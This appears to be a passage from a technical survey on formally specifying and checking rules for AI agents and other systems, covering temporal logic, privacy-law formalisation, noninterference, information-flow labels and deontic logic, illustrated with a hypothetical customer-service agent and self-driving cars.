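LTL cannot express some rules. De Giacomo and Vardi explain that on finite traces it can express exactly what first-order logic can express about an ordered sequence of events, which excludes some kinds of counting. For example, LTL cannot state that every even-numbered message must also go to a supervisor, whatever happens to the others, though a regular expression easily can. They therefore propose a logic that combines LTL with regular expressions, and show that reasoning in it is no harder in the worst case than in LTL. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, LTL with past operators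 can express that an alarm sounds within a given number of steps, but not that the rate of false alarms over a rolling window stays below a limit, because it has no arithmetic.

### Four recurring forms

Most rules about order and time are variations on four forms:

| Form | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never A | □¬DeleteTable | The agent never deletes a database table. |
| A before B | □ ∀x (Refund(x) → ◆Lookup(x)) | The agent refunds an order only after looking it up. |
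| B must follow A | □ ∀r (Request(r) → ◇Answer(r)) | Every request gets an answer. |
| B within 60 seconds of A | □ ∀k (Stolen(k) → ◇[0,60] Freeze(k)) | If a customer reports card k stolen, the agent freezes it within 60 seconds. |

The interval [0,60] restricts "eventually" to events at most 60 seconds later, so each event in the log needs a time stamp. (A deadline can also be part of a duty, which deontic logic handles.)

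These formulas can be weaker than they look. In the second row, one lookup permits any number of refunds on the same order. If the company wants a fresh lookup for each refund, the consequent has to be ●(¬Refund(x) S Lookup(x)), which means that order x was looked up before this refund, with no other refund of x in between.

An agent that pays a refund before looking up the order may still report the right amount, so an evaluation that checks only the final answer will miss the mistake. *AgentLTL* (2026) therefore scores the agent's trace against first-order temporal formulas, without a language model as judge, and locates the part of the procedure that failed. Its specification language builds on Declare, a 2007 framework that describes processes through constraints on finite traces.

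### Safety and liveness

Every violation of a safety property occurs by some finite point in a run. For example, if the property is that an agent never deletes a table, then once it deletes one, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A liveness property is one that no finite part of a run can violate. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines it formally as a property for which every finite trace can be continued so that the whole trace satisfies it.

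"Never A", "A before B" and the running condition are all safety properties. More generally, a formula is a safety property if it consists of □ followed by a part with no future operators, because the events so far then determine whether that part is true. "B must follow A" is a liveness property, because however long Ann has waited for an answer, it may still come.

Adding a 60-second deadline turns this liveness property into a safety property. If the card is still active 61 seconds after the report, no later event can undo the violation. But the log has to show that the time has passed. If the agent hangs after the report and nothing else is logged, no entry marks the end of the 60 seconds. It is therefore sensible to have a clock write an entry at regular intervals.

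For an agent whose runs always end, the distinction is less sharp. De Giacomo and Vardi remark that "liveness" is not quite the right word on finite traces, since every "eventually" condition has been either met or violated by the end of the run. Ann's unanswered request does not violate the condition while the run continues, but it does if the run ends without an answer. The end of the run therefore acts as a deadline, though perhaps nobody chose it deliberately.

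Many rules combine both kinds. "The account stays locked until a member of staff approves", written Locked U Approve, requires that the account not be unlocked before approval (safety) and that approval eventually come (liveness). Clarkson and Schneider (2009) recount in *Hyperproperties* that every property of single runs splits in this way. The two parts need different proofs. To prove safety, one shows that the rule holds at the start and that no step can break it. To prove liveness, one has to find a quantity that shrinks with every step, such as the number of tasks left, so that the agent cannot go on for ever without finishing.

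*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) contains a proof of the first kind. It shows that a trace that complies with the specification before a tool call still complies afterwards, because the system releases only calls that keep the trace compliant. If the model produces no such call within a fixed number of attempts, the system inserts an error call that no rule mentions, so the proof also holds for an agent that only returns errors.

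### US privacy law as temporal logic

Around 2010, researchers tried these operators on two US statutes: HIPAA, which governs health information, and the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act (GLBA), which governs how banks and other financial institutions handle customers' data. In *Privacy Policy Specification and Audit in a Fixed-Point Logic*, DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) report formulas for all the privacy-relevant clauses of both. The formulas and their explanations fill 13 pages for GLBA and more than 100 for HIPAA.

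One of their successors' examples, based on HIPAA, is close to the running condition. A hospital may send a patient's health information only to the patient's doctor for treatment, or if the patient has previously consented. Simplified, with p for the recipient, q for the patient and m for the message, this is

□ ∀p ∀q ∀m (Send(p,m) ∧ About(m,q) → (DoctorOf(p,q) ∧ ForTreatment(m)) ∨ ◆Consent(q,p,m))

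Other clauses refer to both past and future. Under GLBA, a bank may disclose a customer's data to an outside company if it has already notified the customer or does so within 30 days. The consequent therefore has the form ◆Notice ∨ ◇[0,30] Notice, with the interval in days.

Temporal operators alone could not express one GLBA clause. Under this clause, a company that receives customer data from a bank may pass it on only if the bank could lawfully have sent it to the new recipient, so the definition of "may send" refers to itself. DeYoung and colleagues added fixed-point operators, which give such circular definitions an exact meaning, and chose the most permissive solution to avoid adding restrictions that the law does not state.

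Evaluating the formulas was harder than writing them. HIPAA lets a hospital give information about a patient to the police if it believes that the patient's death was suspicious, and no log can show what a hospital believes. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, counted how often this happens in the 84 HIPAA clauses about transmitting information:

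| Predicates in the 84 clauses | Number |
|---|---|
| A program can decide them from the log | 303 |
| A program could decide them after modest changes, such as standard message formats | 402 |
| A person must decide them | 176 |
| Total | 881 |

Even with those changes, a fifth of the predicates would need human judgement. A program could decide 17 of the clauses completely and at least 80% of the predicates in another 24, but none of the predicates in 6 others. These estimates come from the text of the law. Without real data, Garg and colleagues could not tell how often each clause applies, and a hospital's daily traffic may well involve only a few of them.

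Some of the automation also depends on trusting the sender. In the example above, About(m,q) is true if the sender has tagged m as containing q's information. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may not match the text, so a careless or dishonest sender can make the antecedent false.

Their algorithm handles missing information by giving each predicate one of three values: true, false or unknown. It evaluates what it can from the log and returns a shorter formula for the rest. Suppose a message is sent to Ann's doctor without her consent. The algorithm would confirm the recipient and leave the auditor to decide only whether the stated purpose is a form of treatment. If more information arrives, the algorithm can run again on the shorter formula.

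Garg and colleagues designed this method for audits after the fact. Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, later built a monitor that checks events as they arrive. It keeps summaries of past events where it can and searches the log otherwise. On selected HIPAA clauses it ran 2.5 to 6.5 times as fast as searching the log each time, and on GLBA clauses up to 1.5 times as fast. But a program generated the traces at random from the policies, so the experiment measured speed, not how well the formulas fit a real hospital or bank.

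### Possible futures, probabilities and margins

LTL describes what happens in a run, so it cannot express that something remains possible. Suppose the company wants its agent always to be able to hand a conversation to a person, even in runs where it never does. Computation tree logic (CTL) treats the future as a tree and adds A for "on every path" and E for "on some path". With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the rule is AG EF Handover, which means that from every state the agent can reach, some path leads to a handover. De Giacomo and Vardi note the same limit in planning, where LTL can state that an action occurs only if its precondition holds, but not that the action is available whenever its precondition holds. Checking a CTL formula requires a model of the agent, because a log records only the path the agent took.

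Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds a numerical bound. P≥0.999[□¬Leak] means that a run contains no leak with probability at least 0.999, so in 10,000 runs the company should expect at most ten with a leak. For a language model, whose answers vary, this is often more realistic than requiring that no run ever leaks. Checking such a condition requires estimates of the probabilities. Dantas and colleagues describe a system called ProbGuard that learns a Markov chain from recorded runs. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard's estimates are of little use if customers start asking for different things.

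Signal temporal logic (STL) is used for conditions on quantities that vary continuously. A formula's robustness measures by how much the condition holds or fails. Suppose a robot in the company's warehouse must stay at least 0.5 metres from people for the next 10 seconds, written □[0,10](distance ≥ 0.5). If its closest distance to a person in that time is 0.62 metres, the robustness is 0.12. If its closest distance is 0.45 metres, the robustness is −0.05 and the condition is false. Robots with robustness 0.01 and 0.4 both pass, but an engineer would want to look at the first because it passed by only a centimetre.

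### Leaks that show only in comparison

The definition of a leak used so far, a message that contains a field of someone's record, misses messages that reveal what is in the record without containing any of it. Suppose Ann's landlord writes to ask whether she owes the company money. If she owes nothing, the agent replies "I can't discuss other customers' accounts." If she is in debt, it replies "I can't discuss that account at the moment." Neither reply contains a field of the record, so Comply is true both times, but a landlord who has noticed the pattern still learns whether Ann is in debt.

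This agent violates noninterference. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) describes noninterference as the requirement that runs whose inputs differ only in their secrets look the same to the observer. Here the secret is Ann's debt, the other input is the landlord's question, and the observer sees only the reply.

No single run can show a violation. To see why, call the two replies A and B and consider three agents:

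| Agent | Reply if Ann owes nothing | Reply if Ann is in debt | Reveals the debt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | no |
| Always B | B | B | no |
| Mixed | A | B | **yes** |

Suppose a test checks each run separately and passes an agent if all its runs pass. An agent that always replies A leaks nothing about Ann's debt, so the test should pass it and must therefore accept the run "Ann owes nothing, reply A". For the same reason, it should pass an agent that always replies B and must accept the run "Ann is in debt, reply B". But these are the only two runs of an agent that replies A when Ann owes nothing and B when she is in debt, so the test also passes this agent, whose reply reveals whether she is in debt. Any test of this kind will either pass an agent that leaks or fail one that does not, so a monitor watching one run cannot confirm such a leak.

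Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of runs, and the set of all the system's runs must be one of them. Some hyperproperties don't concern secrets, such as "the mean response time over all runs is below one second". This is a hyperproperty because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

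An update that only removes some of an agent's possible runs cannot make it violate an ordinary property it satisfied before, but it can make it violate a hyperproperty such as noninterference. Suppose the agent used to pick reply A or B at random, whatever Ann owed. After an update, it always picks A for customers without debts and B for debtors. Each of its runs was possible before the update, but the reply now reveals whether Ann has debts. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit at random, and a permitted refinement that always outputs the secret.

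### Noninterference as a formula

LTL cannot state noninterference because its formulas describe one run at a time. CTL can quantify over several paths, but *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) explains that once a CTL formula moves to a second path, it can no longer refer to the first. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, solved this with HyperLTL, which gives each run a name, such as π or π′, so that a formula can compare them. A simple version of noninterference for the customer-service agent is

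∀π ∀π′ (□ SameRequests(π,π′) → □ SameMessages(π,π′))

The formula requires that if outsiders send the same requests throughout any two runs, they get the same messages in both. Ann's record does not appear in the formula, but the two runs may differ in anything except the requests, so the messages must be the same whatever the record contains.

This is too strict for an agent with work to do. "One parcel is ready for collection" depends on the company's records, and the courier has to know it. Clarkson and colleagues discuss a similar case, a password checker, which must reveal whether the password is correct. Their solution is to put the permitted disclosure into the antecedent:

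∀π ∀π′ (□ SameRequests(π,π′) ∧ □ SameReleased(π,π′) → □ SameMessages(π,π′))

SameReleased means that the two runs match on everything the company may disclose, such as whether a parcel is ready and any field Ann has agreed to share. The formula now compares only matching runs, so the messages may depend on those facts but on nothing else.

A condition can also allow a limited leak. To permit at most n bits, Clarkson and colleagues require that no 2ⁿ + 1 runs have the same public inputs but outputs that all differ. For n = 1, this rules out any three such runs. The mixed agent meets this limit because it has only two possible replies to any given question. Whether leaking one bit is harmless depends on what the bit reveals, and Ann would probably not want her landlord to learn this one.

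Randomness is a further difficulty. A language model may word the same answer differently each time, which violates the formula even if the wording has nothing to do with Ann. Generalized noninterference is more tolerant:

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ (SameSecrets(π,π″) ∧ SamePublic(π′,π″))

For any two runs, there must be a third with the secrets of one and the public events of the other. Any reply that the landlord could get if Ann owed nothing must also be possible if she were in debt, and vice versa. But the formula doesn't account for how likely each reply is. Suppose the agent gives reply B to 90% of questions about debtors and 10% of questions about other customers, and reply A otherwise. Both replies are possible in both cases, so the formula holds. Yet if the landlord initially thought there was a 50% chance that Ann was in debt, a single reply B raises that probability to 90%. Clarkson and colleagues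 left policies about probabilities to later work. A company can at least test for such leaks by asking the same question many times, changing only the debt in a test record, and comparing how often each reply occurs.

Whether a program leaks information also depends on what an observer can see. Clarkson and colleagues give a program that counts a secret number down to zero and outputs nothing. It satisfies a strict form of noninterference, but anyone who can time it learns roughly how large the number was. An agent that takes longer over customers with long payment histories leaks information in the same way, and a check won't detect this unless the trace includes response times.

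### Blockaid's pairs of databases

Blockaid (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) enforces noninterference for web applications. It sits between the application and its database, checks each query, and blocks any that could reveal something the user may not see. The policy is a list of views, which are queries that together define what a user may know. In the paper's example of a shared calendar, users may see everyone's names, their own attendance, the details of events they attend, and who else attends those events.

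Let Q₁, …, Qₙ be the queries the application has made so far for the current web request, and O₁, …, Oₙ the answers. A new query Q complies with the policy if, for every pair of possible databases D₁ and D₂,

(every view V has V(D₁) = V(D₂)) ∧ (every i has Qᵢ(D₁) = Oᵢ and Qᵢ(D₂) = Oᵢ) → Q(D₁) = Q(D₂)

The antecedent selects pairs of databases that agree on everything the user may see and both fit the answers so far, so the user cannot tell them apart. Blockaid allows the query only if it returns the same answer on both databases in every such pair.

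Suppose the application asks for the title of event 5 on behalf of user 2. Take two databases in which user 2 does not attend event 5. They differ only in the event's title, which is "Budget" in one and "Redundancies" in the other. Every view gives the same result on both databases, but the query gives different answers, so Blockaid blocks it. Blockaid would block the query even if user 2 does attend the event, because the application has not yet established this.

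Now suppose the application first checks whether user 2 attends event 5, and the answer is yes. This rules out every database in which user 2 does not attend. In the rest, event 5 is among the events whose details user 2 may see, so any two databases with the same view contents must also have the same title for event 5, and Blockaid allows the query.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if only compliant queries get through, the application's response depends only on the request, the user's identity and what the views reveal. They also prove the converse, that a system that judges each query from the query and the preceding trace cannot safely allow a noncompliant query. The proofs assume the application is deterministic, and the method covers reading from the database but not writing to it.

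Although one run cannot show a violation, Blockaid can look for a possible one by giving an SMT solver the definition and having it search for a pair of databases that would give different answers. It may therefore block a query whose answer the application would never have shown to anyone. Existing applications often make such queries. Spree, a program for online shops and one of the three applications that Zhang and colleagues tested, fetches an order first and only then checks that the user may see it. Developers have to change such an application so that it fetches only data the user may see. Once Blockaid had stored its earlier decisions for reuse, it added 2% to 12% to the median page load time.

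This would solve only part of the problem for the customer-service agent. Blockaid treats everything the application fetches as visible to the user. This works well when the agent is answering Ben, because it has no reason to open Ann's record. But when the agent writes to a courier about Ann's parcel, it has to read her record and withhold most of it from the courier. Preventing a leak in that case requires tracking the data after the agent has read it.

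### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow tracking attaches a label to each piece of data and carries it over to anything computed from that data. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), each computation has a current label that summarises all the data it has observed so far. Once the agent has read Ann's record, the label includes her confidential data for the rest of the computation, and writing to a destination that may not receive that data raises an error. The label therefore serves the same purpose as ◆Read(c) without requiring a search through the log.

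*SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep running across several queries, gives each value two labels, one for how confidential it is and one for how far its source can be trusted. A combination of two values gets the higher confidentiality and the lower trust of the two. For example, a message that combines Ann's number (confidential, trusted) with a sentence from a website (public, untrusted) is confidential and untrusted. The system checks the labels wherever data cross a security boundary, such as in an outgoing e-mail.

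Labels can catch the landlord's case, which a search for fields misses. If the model wrote its reply from text that included Ann's debt, the reply inherits the debt's label, however the agent worded it. But so does every other message the model writes from that text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that nobody yet knows how to pass labels through a language model accurately, so the only safe assumption is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. After a while everything carries every label, and the harmless note that a parcel is ready is treated as being as confidential as Ann's medical notes. The company would then in effect be following the crude rule that an agent may send nothing after reading a file.

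*SafeFlow* (2026), which tracks labels across several agents, handles this with explicit exceptions. It blocks a message if a forbidden path leads from a sensitive read to an external send, unless the task needs the message and the recipient is authorised. The model cannot remove a label by giving an explanation. The exception lets the note to the courier through, but someone still has to define "the task needs it" strictly enough to block a message that adds Ann's number for convenience.

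Another approach keeps the data out of the model's text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes systems that replace sensitive values with variables. This reduces the spread of labels and keeps the guarantee deterministic, but adds considerable running time. The model might write "call PHONE_1 on arrival", and a program would check the variable's label against the recipient before inserting Ann's number. This works when the agent only has to pass a value on. If it has to decide whether Ann may pay by invoice, some component must read her debt, and the decision reveals part of that information.

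## Duties, permissions and exceptions in deontic logic

The running condition becomes false when the agent sends a courier Ann's phone number without her consent, and it stays false whatever happens next. It is false whether the agent tells Ann about the leak within the hour or keeps quiet. The company would want to distinguish these two cases, because people often attach a further duty to a broken rule. Here, the agent ought not to send the number, but if it does, it ought to notify Ann.

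Temporal logic has no operator for "ought". Suppose someone writes the duty as □¬Send, "the agent never sends the number", and adds a rule for the case where the agent breaks it:

□¬Send ∧ Send → Notify

The antecedent of (□¬Send ∧ Send) → ◇Notify can never be true, because "always" (□) includes the present event. The rule therefore holds vacuously, and would do so even if its consequent were "delete the database". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, use this point to argue that temporal logic alone is unsuitable for reasoning about duties. Leaving out □¬Send gives Send → ◇Notify, which does require a notification. But a run in which the agent leaks the number and then notifies Ann satisfies this formula, so the formula does not mark the leak as wrong.

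### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic adds an operator O, where O(p) means that it ought to be the case that p. Two more operators follow from it:

- P(p) := ¬O(¬p), "p is permitted", because there is no duty to the contrary
- F(p) := O(¬p), "p is forbidden" (in CTL, the letter F meant "eventually")

The best-known system, standard deontic logic, developed from work that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. It consists of ordinary propositional logic, a rule that every theorem is obligatory, and two axioms:

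- K: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q))
- D: O(p) → ¬O(¬p)

Under axiom K, if p → q and p are both obligatory, then q is obligatory too. Axiom D rules out conflicting duties. The system omits O(p) → p because agents do not always do what they ought to.

Logicians usually interpret these formulas using possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things could be. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), each world has a set of worlds that are acceptable relative to it. O(p) is true if p holds in all of the acceptable worlds, P(p) if p holds in at least one, and F(p) if p holds in none. The actual world need not be acceptable, so a duty can exist and still be broken. D holds because there is always at least one acceptable world, and p and ¬p cannot both be true in it.

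This definition has odd results. If p is true in every acceptable world, so is "p or q", so O(p) implies O(p ∨ q). For example, if the agent ought to delete Ann's old address, then it ought to delete the address or publish it. This is harmless as a description of the acceptable worlds, but a program that treated every derived duty as an instruction could fulfil this one by publishing the address.

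A conditional duty can take two forms, depending on whether O covers the whole implication or only its consequent:

| | O(p → q) | p → O(q) |
|---|---|---|
| Given O(p) | O(q) follows | O(q) does not follow |
| Given p | O(q) does not follow | O(q) follows |
| Automatically true if | p is forbidden | p is false |

The last row causes most of the problems. If sending Ann's record is forbidden, the agent doesn't send it in any acceptable world, so "it ought to be that if the agent sends the record, it notifies Ann" and "it ought to be that if the agent sends the record, it also sends her medical notes" are both automatically true. The operator F needs similar care because F(p → q) is equivalent to O(p ∧ ¬q). Priya and Rao's ban on an implication went wrong for this reason.

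### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described four sentences that seem consistent but become contradictory in standard deontic logic. His example was about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. The same problem can arise for the customer-service agent. Let s mean "the agent sends Ann's record to an outsider" and n mean "the agent notifies Ann of a leak".

| Line | Sentence | Formula |
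|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent ought not to send the record. | O(¬s) |
| 2 | It ought to be that if the agent does not send the record, it does not notify Ann. | O(¬s → ¬n) |
| 3 | If the agent sends the record, it ought to notify Ann. | s → O(n) |
| 4 | The agent sends the record. | s |

The second sentence is there because a notification without a leak would be a false alarm. The third is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises when someone breaks another duty. A contradiction follows in four steps:

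| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | O(¬s) → O(¬n) | line 2 and axiom K |
| 6 | O(¬n) | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O(n) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O(¬n) | line 7 and axiom D |

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. Everything follows from a contradiction in this logic, so a program reasoning from these rules could derive any duty once the agent leaked a record.

Rewriting lines 2 and 3 in the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If line 3 becomes O(s → n), it follows from line 1. If line 2 becomes ¬s → O(¬n), it follows from line 4, which makes its antecedent false. Yet in English, none of the four sentences follows from the others.

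Giving up axiom D does not help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* notes that lines 6 and 7 would still make it obligatory both to notify Ann and not to notify her, and under K one such conflict makes everything obligatory. Lines 1 and 7 also imply O(¬s ∧ n), which means the agent ought both not to send the record and to notify Ann that it did. This stranger consequence is known as the pragmatic oddity.

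### Conditional and defeasible duties

One response is to give conditional duties an operator of their own. O(q|p) means that q ought to hold given p, and a logic with this two-place operator is called dyadic. To interpret it, one ranks the possible worlds from best to worst instead of dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable. O(q|p) is then true if q holds in all the best worlds among those where p is true. For the agent, a sensible ranking would be:

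| Rank | Sends the record | Notifies Ann |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 (worst) | yes | no |

In the best world overall, the agent does not send the record. In the best world where it does not send the record, it does not notify Ann, so O(¬n|¬s) is true. In the best world where it does send the record, it notifies her, so O(n|s) is true. All four of Chisholm's sentences now hold without contradiction, even though the actual world is one of the bottom two.

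This approach makes it harder to say what the agent ought to do now. One could allow factual detachment, which derives O(q) from p and O(q|p), or deontic detachment, which derives O(q) from O(p) and O(q|p). After the leak, factual detachment gives a duty to notify Ann and deontic detachment gives a duty not to, so allowing both brings the contradiction back. The ranking supports only deontic detachment, so it gives an unconditional duty not to notify Ann even after the leak, when the company needs the opposite instruction.

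Unrestricted factual detachment has its own difficulties. In a case Forrester published in 1984, a man ought not to kill his mother but, if he does, ought to kill her gently. For the agent, the rule might be that if it sends the record, it ought to encrypt it. If the agent does send the record, then by factual detachment it ought to send the record encrypted. But sending the record encrypted implies sending it, so in standard deontic logic the agent also ought to send the record.

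José Carmo and Andrew Jones (2002) allow factual detachment only when the condition is fixed, meaning that nothing the agent is still prepared to do could change it. Their logic also distinguishes ideal duties from actual ones. After the leak, the agent ideally ought to have neither sent the record nor notified Ann, but its actual duty is to notify her. One objection, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that whether a condition is fixed depends partly on what the agent has decided to do. An agent that had decided to send the record, but could still change its mind, would no longer have an actual duty not to send it. The company could avoid this problem by treating the sending as fixed only once the mail server has accepted the message.

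Another option is a defeasible conditional, whose conclusion holds unless other information overrides it. In a system that Bonevac proposed in 1998, the duty that follows from the facts takes precedence, so the agent ought to notify Ann, and the duty not to notify her is no longer derivable. The encyclopedia's objection is that this does not clearly distinguish breaking a duty from cancelling it. Ann's consent to the courier having her number cancels the prohibition, and the agent then owes her nothing. If the agent sends the number without her consent, the prohibition still applies and the agent has broken it. The difference matters to the company because a log that records both cases as "prohibition overridden" would not show an auditor whether the agent had broken a duty.

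Time stamps resolve some of these puzzles, because the duty not to send applies before the message leaves and the duty to notify applies afterwards. They do not help when both duties apply at the same time, as in "the log ought not to contain customer data, but if it does, the data ought to be encrypted".

### Turning a duty back into an implication

The logicians Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently found a way to define duties without a special operator. Let V mean "a violation has occurred". In Anderson's version,

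O(p) := □(¬p → V)

Here □ means "necessarily" rather than "always". The duty not to send the record becomes "necessarily, if the agent sends the record, a violation has occurred". A further axiom, ¬□V, guarantees that a violation can always be avoided.

Axiom D then has a short proof. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, □(¬p → V) and □(p → V) would both be true. Since p is either true or false in every world, V would be true in all of them, which contradicts ¬□V. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every theorem of standard deontic logic is still a theorem after the translation. The definition also yields a new theorem, O(p) → ◇p, so whatever is obligatory is possible.

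Chisholm's contradiction also remains. The definition also doesn't distinguish one violation from another. Once the agent has sent the record, V is true whether or not it notifies Ann, so a duty to notify her after a leak adds nothing. The definition may also be circular as an explanation of duty, since a violation is presumably a failure to do what one ought to do.

For checking a log, giving V some blanks solves the practical part of the problem. The company can define V(m,c) as true at an event if the agent sends m there in violation of the running condition for customer c:

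V(m,c) := Output(m) ∧ ◆Read(c) ∧ ¬Comply(m,c)

The contrary-to-duty obligation is then an ordinary temporal formula, with the interval in hours:

□ ∀m ∀c (V(m,c) → ◇[0,24] Notify(c,m))

A program can now sort runs into those without a leak, those where the agent notified every affected customer in time, and those where it did not. This requires only a compliance predicate and an implication, not O. However, the company loses the ability to reason about the duties themselves. The two formulas do not show what is permitted, and checking whether two duties conflict requires a separate test, such as using a solver to search for a run that satisfies both.

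### Whether temporal logic is enough for norms

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that temporal logic may be unsuitable for legal norms, even for checking compliance. The argument uses a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

- Collecting personal information (A) is forbidden without a court order (C).
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it (B) excuses the collection.
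- Collecting medical information (D) is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the offence of collecting it, but the organisation was never permitted to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed.

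To formalise the act, Governatori represents a prohibition as "never" and a permission as "eventually", because permission is the absence of a prohibition, and "not never" means "eventually". This gives four formulas, where ¬A ⊗ B means that A never happens or that B follows a case of A:

| Formula | Intended meaning | Value on the example run |
|---|---|---|
| ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | without a court order, collecting personal information is forbidden, but destroying it makes up for this | true, because B follows A |
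| C → ◇A | with a court order, collecting it is permitted | true, because C is false |
| □¬A → □¬D | if collecting it is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | true, because A happens |
| ◇A → ◇D | if collecting it is permitted, so is collecting medical information | true, because A and D both happen |

The run passes all four, although it is illegal.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. The second formula wrongly treats "permitted" as "will eventually happen", so an organisation that has a court order but never collects personal information violates it. The third wrongly treats "A is forbidden" as "A never happens", so a single illegal collection of personal information makes the formula true whatever the organisation does with medical information.

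They classify the runs directly instead:

| Class of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | □(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| Compliant after making amends | ◇(¬C ∧ A) ∧ □(¬C ∧ A → ◇B) ∧ □(¬C → ¬D) |
| Violating | ◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B))) |

Every run belongs to exactly one class, and the example run is in the third because the organisation collects medical information without a court order. This classification refutes the claim that temporal logic cannot separate legal runs from illegal ones. The formulas need more work before anyone uses them on a real log. For example, B has no deadline, and one act of destruction excuses any number of earlier collections unless the predicates specify the item collected.

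Governatori had already conceded that the paradox defeats only one formalisation, and that standard deontic logic has the same problem. The remaining objection is that people must first work out which runs are legal, and the formula merely records their conclusion. This is partly right. Alechina and colleagues replaced "permitted to collect personal information" with C by hand, because a court order is the only ground for permission in the act. If parliament added a second ground, such as consent, someone would have to find and change every formula containing C. With a permission operator, the rule "if collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information" could stay unchanged, and the new cases could be derived from it. Temporal logic is therefore enough for a handful of stable rules, but the case for deontic operators is stronger when there are many rules that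 refer to each other and keep changing.

Exceptions raise the same maintenance problem. "Collecting is forbidden" and "with a court order, collecting is permitted" contradict each other as soon as there is a court order. Governatori resolves this by adding ¬C (no court order) to the prohibition's antecedent, just as the exception for replies to Ann added ¬ToSubject to the antecedent of the running condition. Each new exception then requires editing an old rule.

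### What a self-driving car ought to see to

The temporal formulas and standard deontic logic do not express who has a duty or whether that agent can fulfil it. For example, "the car will change lanes" may be true because the car skids. Logics of agency therefore have an operator for "the agent sees to it that p", which requires p to hold in every future that the agent's chosen action leaves open. A stricter, "deliberative" version also requires that p was not inevitable.

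Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a deontic logic developed by John Horty to analyse Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars proposed by Intel's Mobileye division. Each possible future has a numerical value. An action is optimal unless some alternative is better regardless of what the other drivers do. The car ought to see to it that p if every optimal action guarantees p.

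In this logic, breaking one duty can create another without a separate rule. In one example, a car behind a slower one can stay in its lane or overtake by entering the oncoming lane. Staying has the higher value, so the car ought not to change lanes. If it does anyway, the best remaining futures are those where it returns quickly, so it then ought to get back into its lane within two time steps. The drawback is that the duties are only as good as the values someone assigns. Anything that happens to be true in all the optimal futures also becomes a duty, perhaps including a limit on the motor's energy use.

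Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, improve on their earlier formulas for the Mobileye rules. They leave out two of the six rules as too vague to formalise, one about areas with limited visibility and one about avoiding accidents without causing others. "Do not hit someone from behind" has two plausible versions. In the first, the car ought to see to it that there is no collision, and this duty lapses if a collision becomes unavoidable. In the second, the car ought to refrain from deliberately seeing to it that there is a collision. The second is easier to satisfy in an uncertain world, but perhaps too easy, because a car that follows much too closely still satisfies it as long as some future without a collision remains.

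The rule "Right-of-way is given, not taken" produces the first unwelcome consequence. Let p mean that the car proceeds and g that everyone else has given way to it. The car ought to see to it that it does not proceed without the others giving way, which is ¬(p ∧ ¬g), or equivalently ¬p ∨ g. Suppose it is sliding on a wet road and cannot stop:

1. Every optimal action guarantees ¬p ∨ g.
2. The car proceeds in every possible future, so ¬p is false in all of them.
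3. Every optimal action therefore guarantees g.

So the car ought to make everyone else give way, although it has no control over them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace the formula with a duty to see to it that the car never proceeds unless it has been granted the right of way. But "if not granted, then not proceeding" has the same form, ¬p ∨ g, with g now meaning "granted", so the same three steps lead to a duty to have been granted the right of way. The refraining version of the first rule would avoid this, since a car that cannot stop is not deliberately taking anything.

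The second consequence is that a self-driving car is permitted to deliberately cause an accident between other cars. The Mobileye proposal makes a car responsible only for avoiding accidents that involve itself. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret this as permission not to refrain from facilitating an accident between two others, for example by braking repeatedly so that the car behind brakes too and another runs into it. With D for "deliberately sees to it that" and a for the accident, refraining is D¬D(a), and refraining from refraining is D¬D¬D(a). A theorem of the logic makes the latter equivalent to D(a), deliberately bringing about the accident.

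The derivation is valid, but D(a) requires the accident to happen in every future that the car's action leaves open, and repeated braking only makes an accident more likely. The result therefore covers only accidents that the car makes certain, which excludes most of what people would call facilitating an accident. It is still fair to criticise the proposal for not forbidding even the extreme case, in which the car makes an accident certain.

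The choice between obligation and permission changes what the rule about changing lanes requires of a car. In 2020 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised the rule as an obligation not to wait for a perfect gap, and emphasised that the car must sometimes force its way in. In 2021 they formalised it as a permission, so the car may drive assertively but may also wait.

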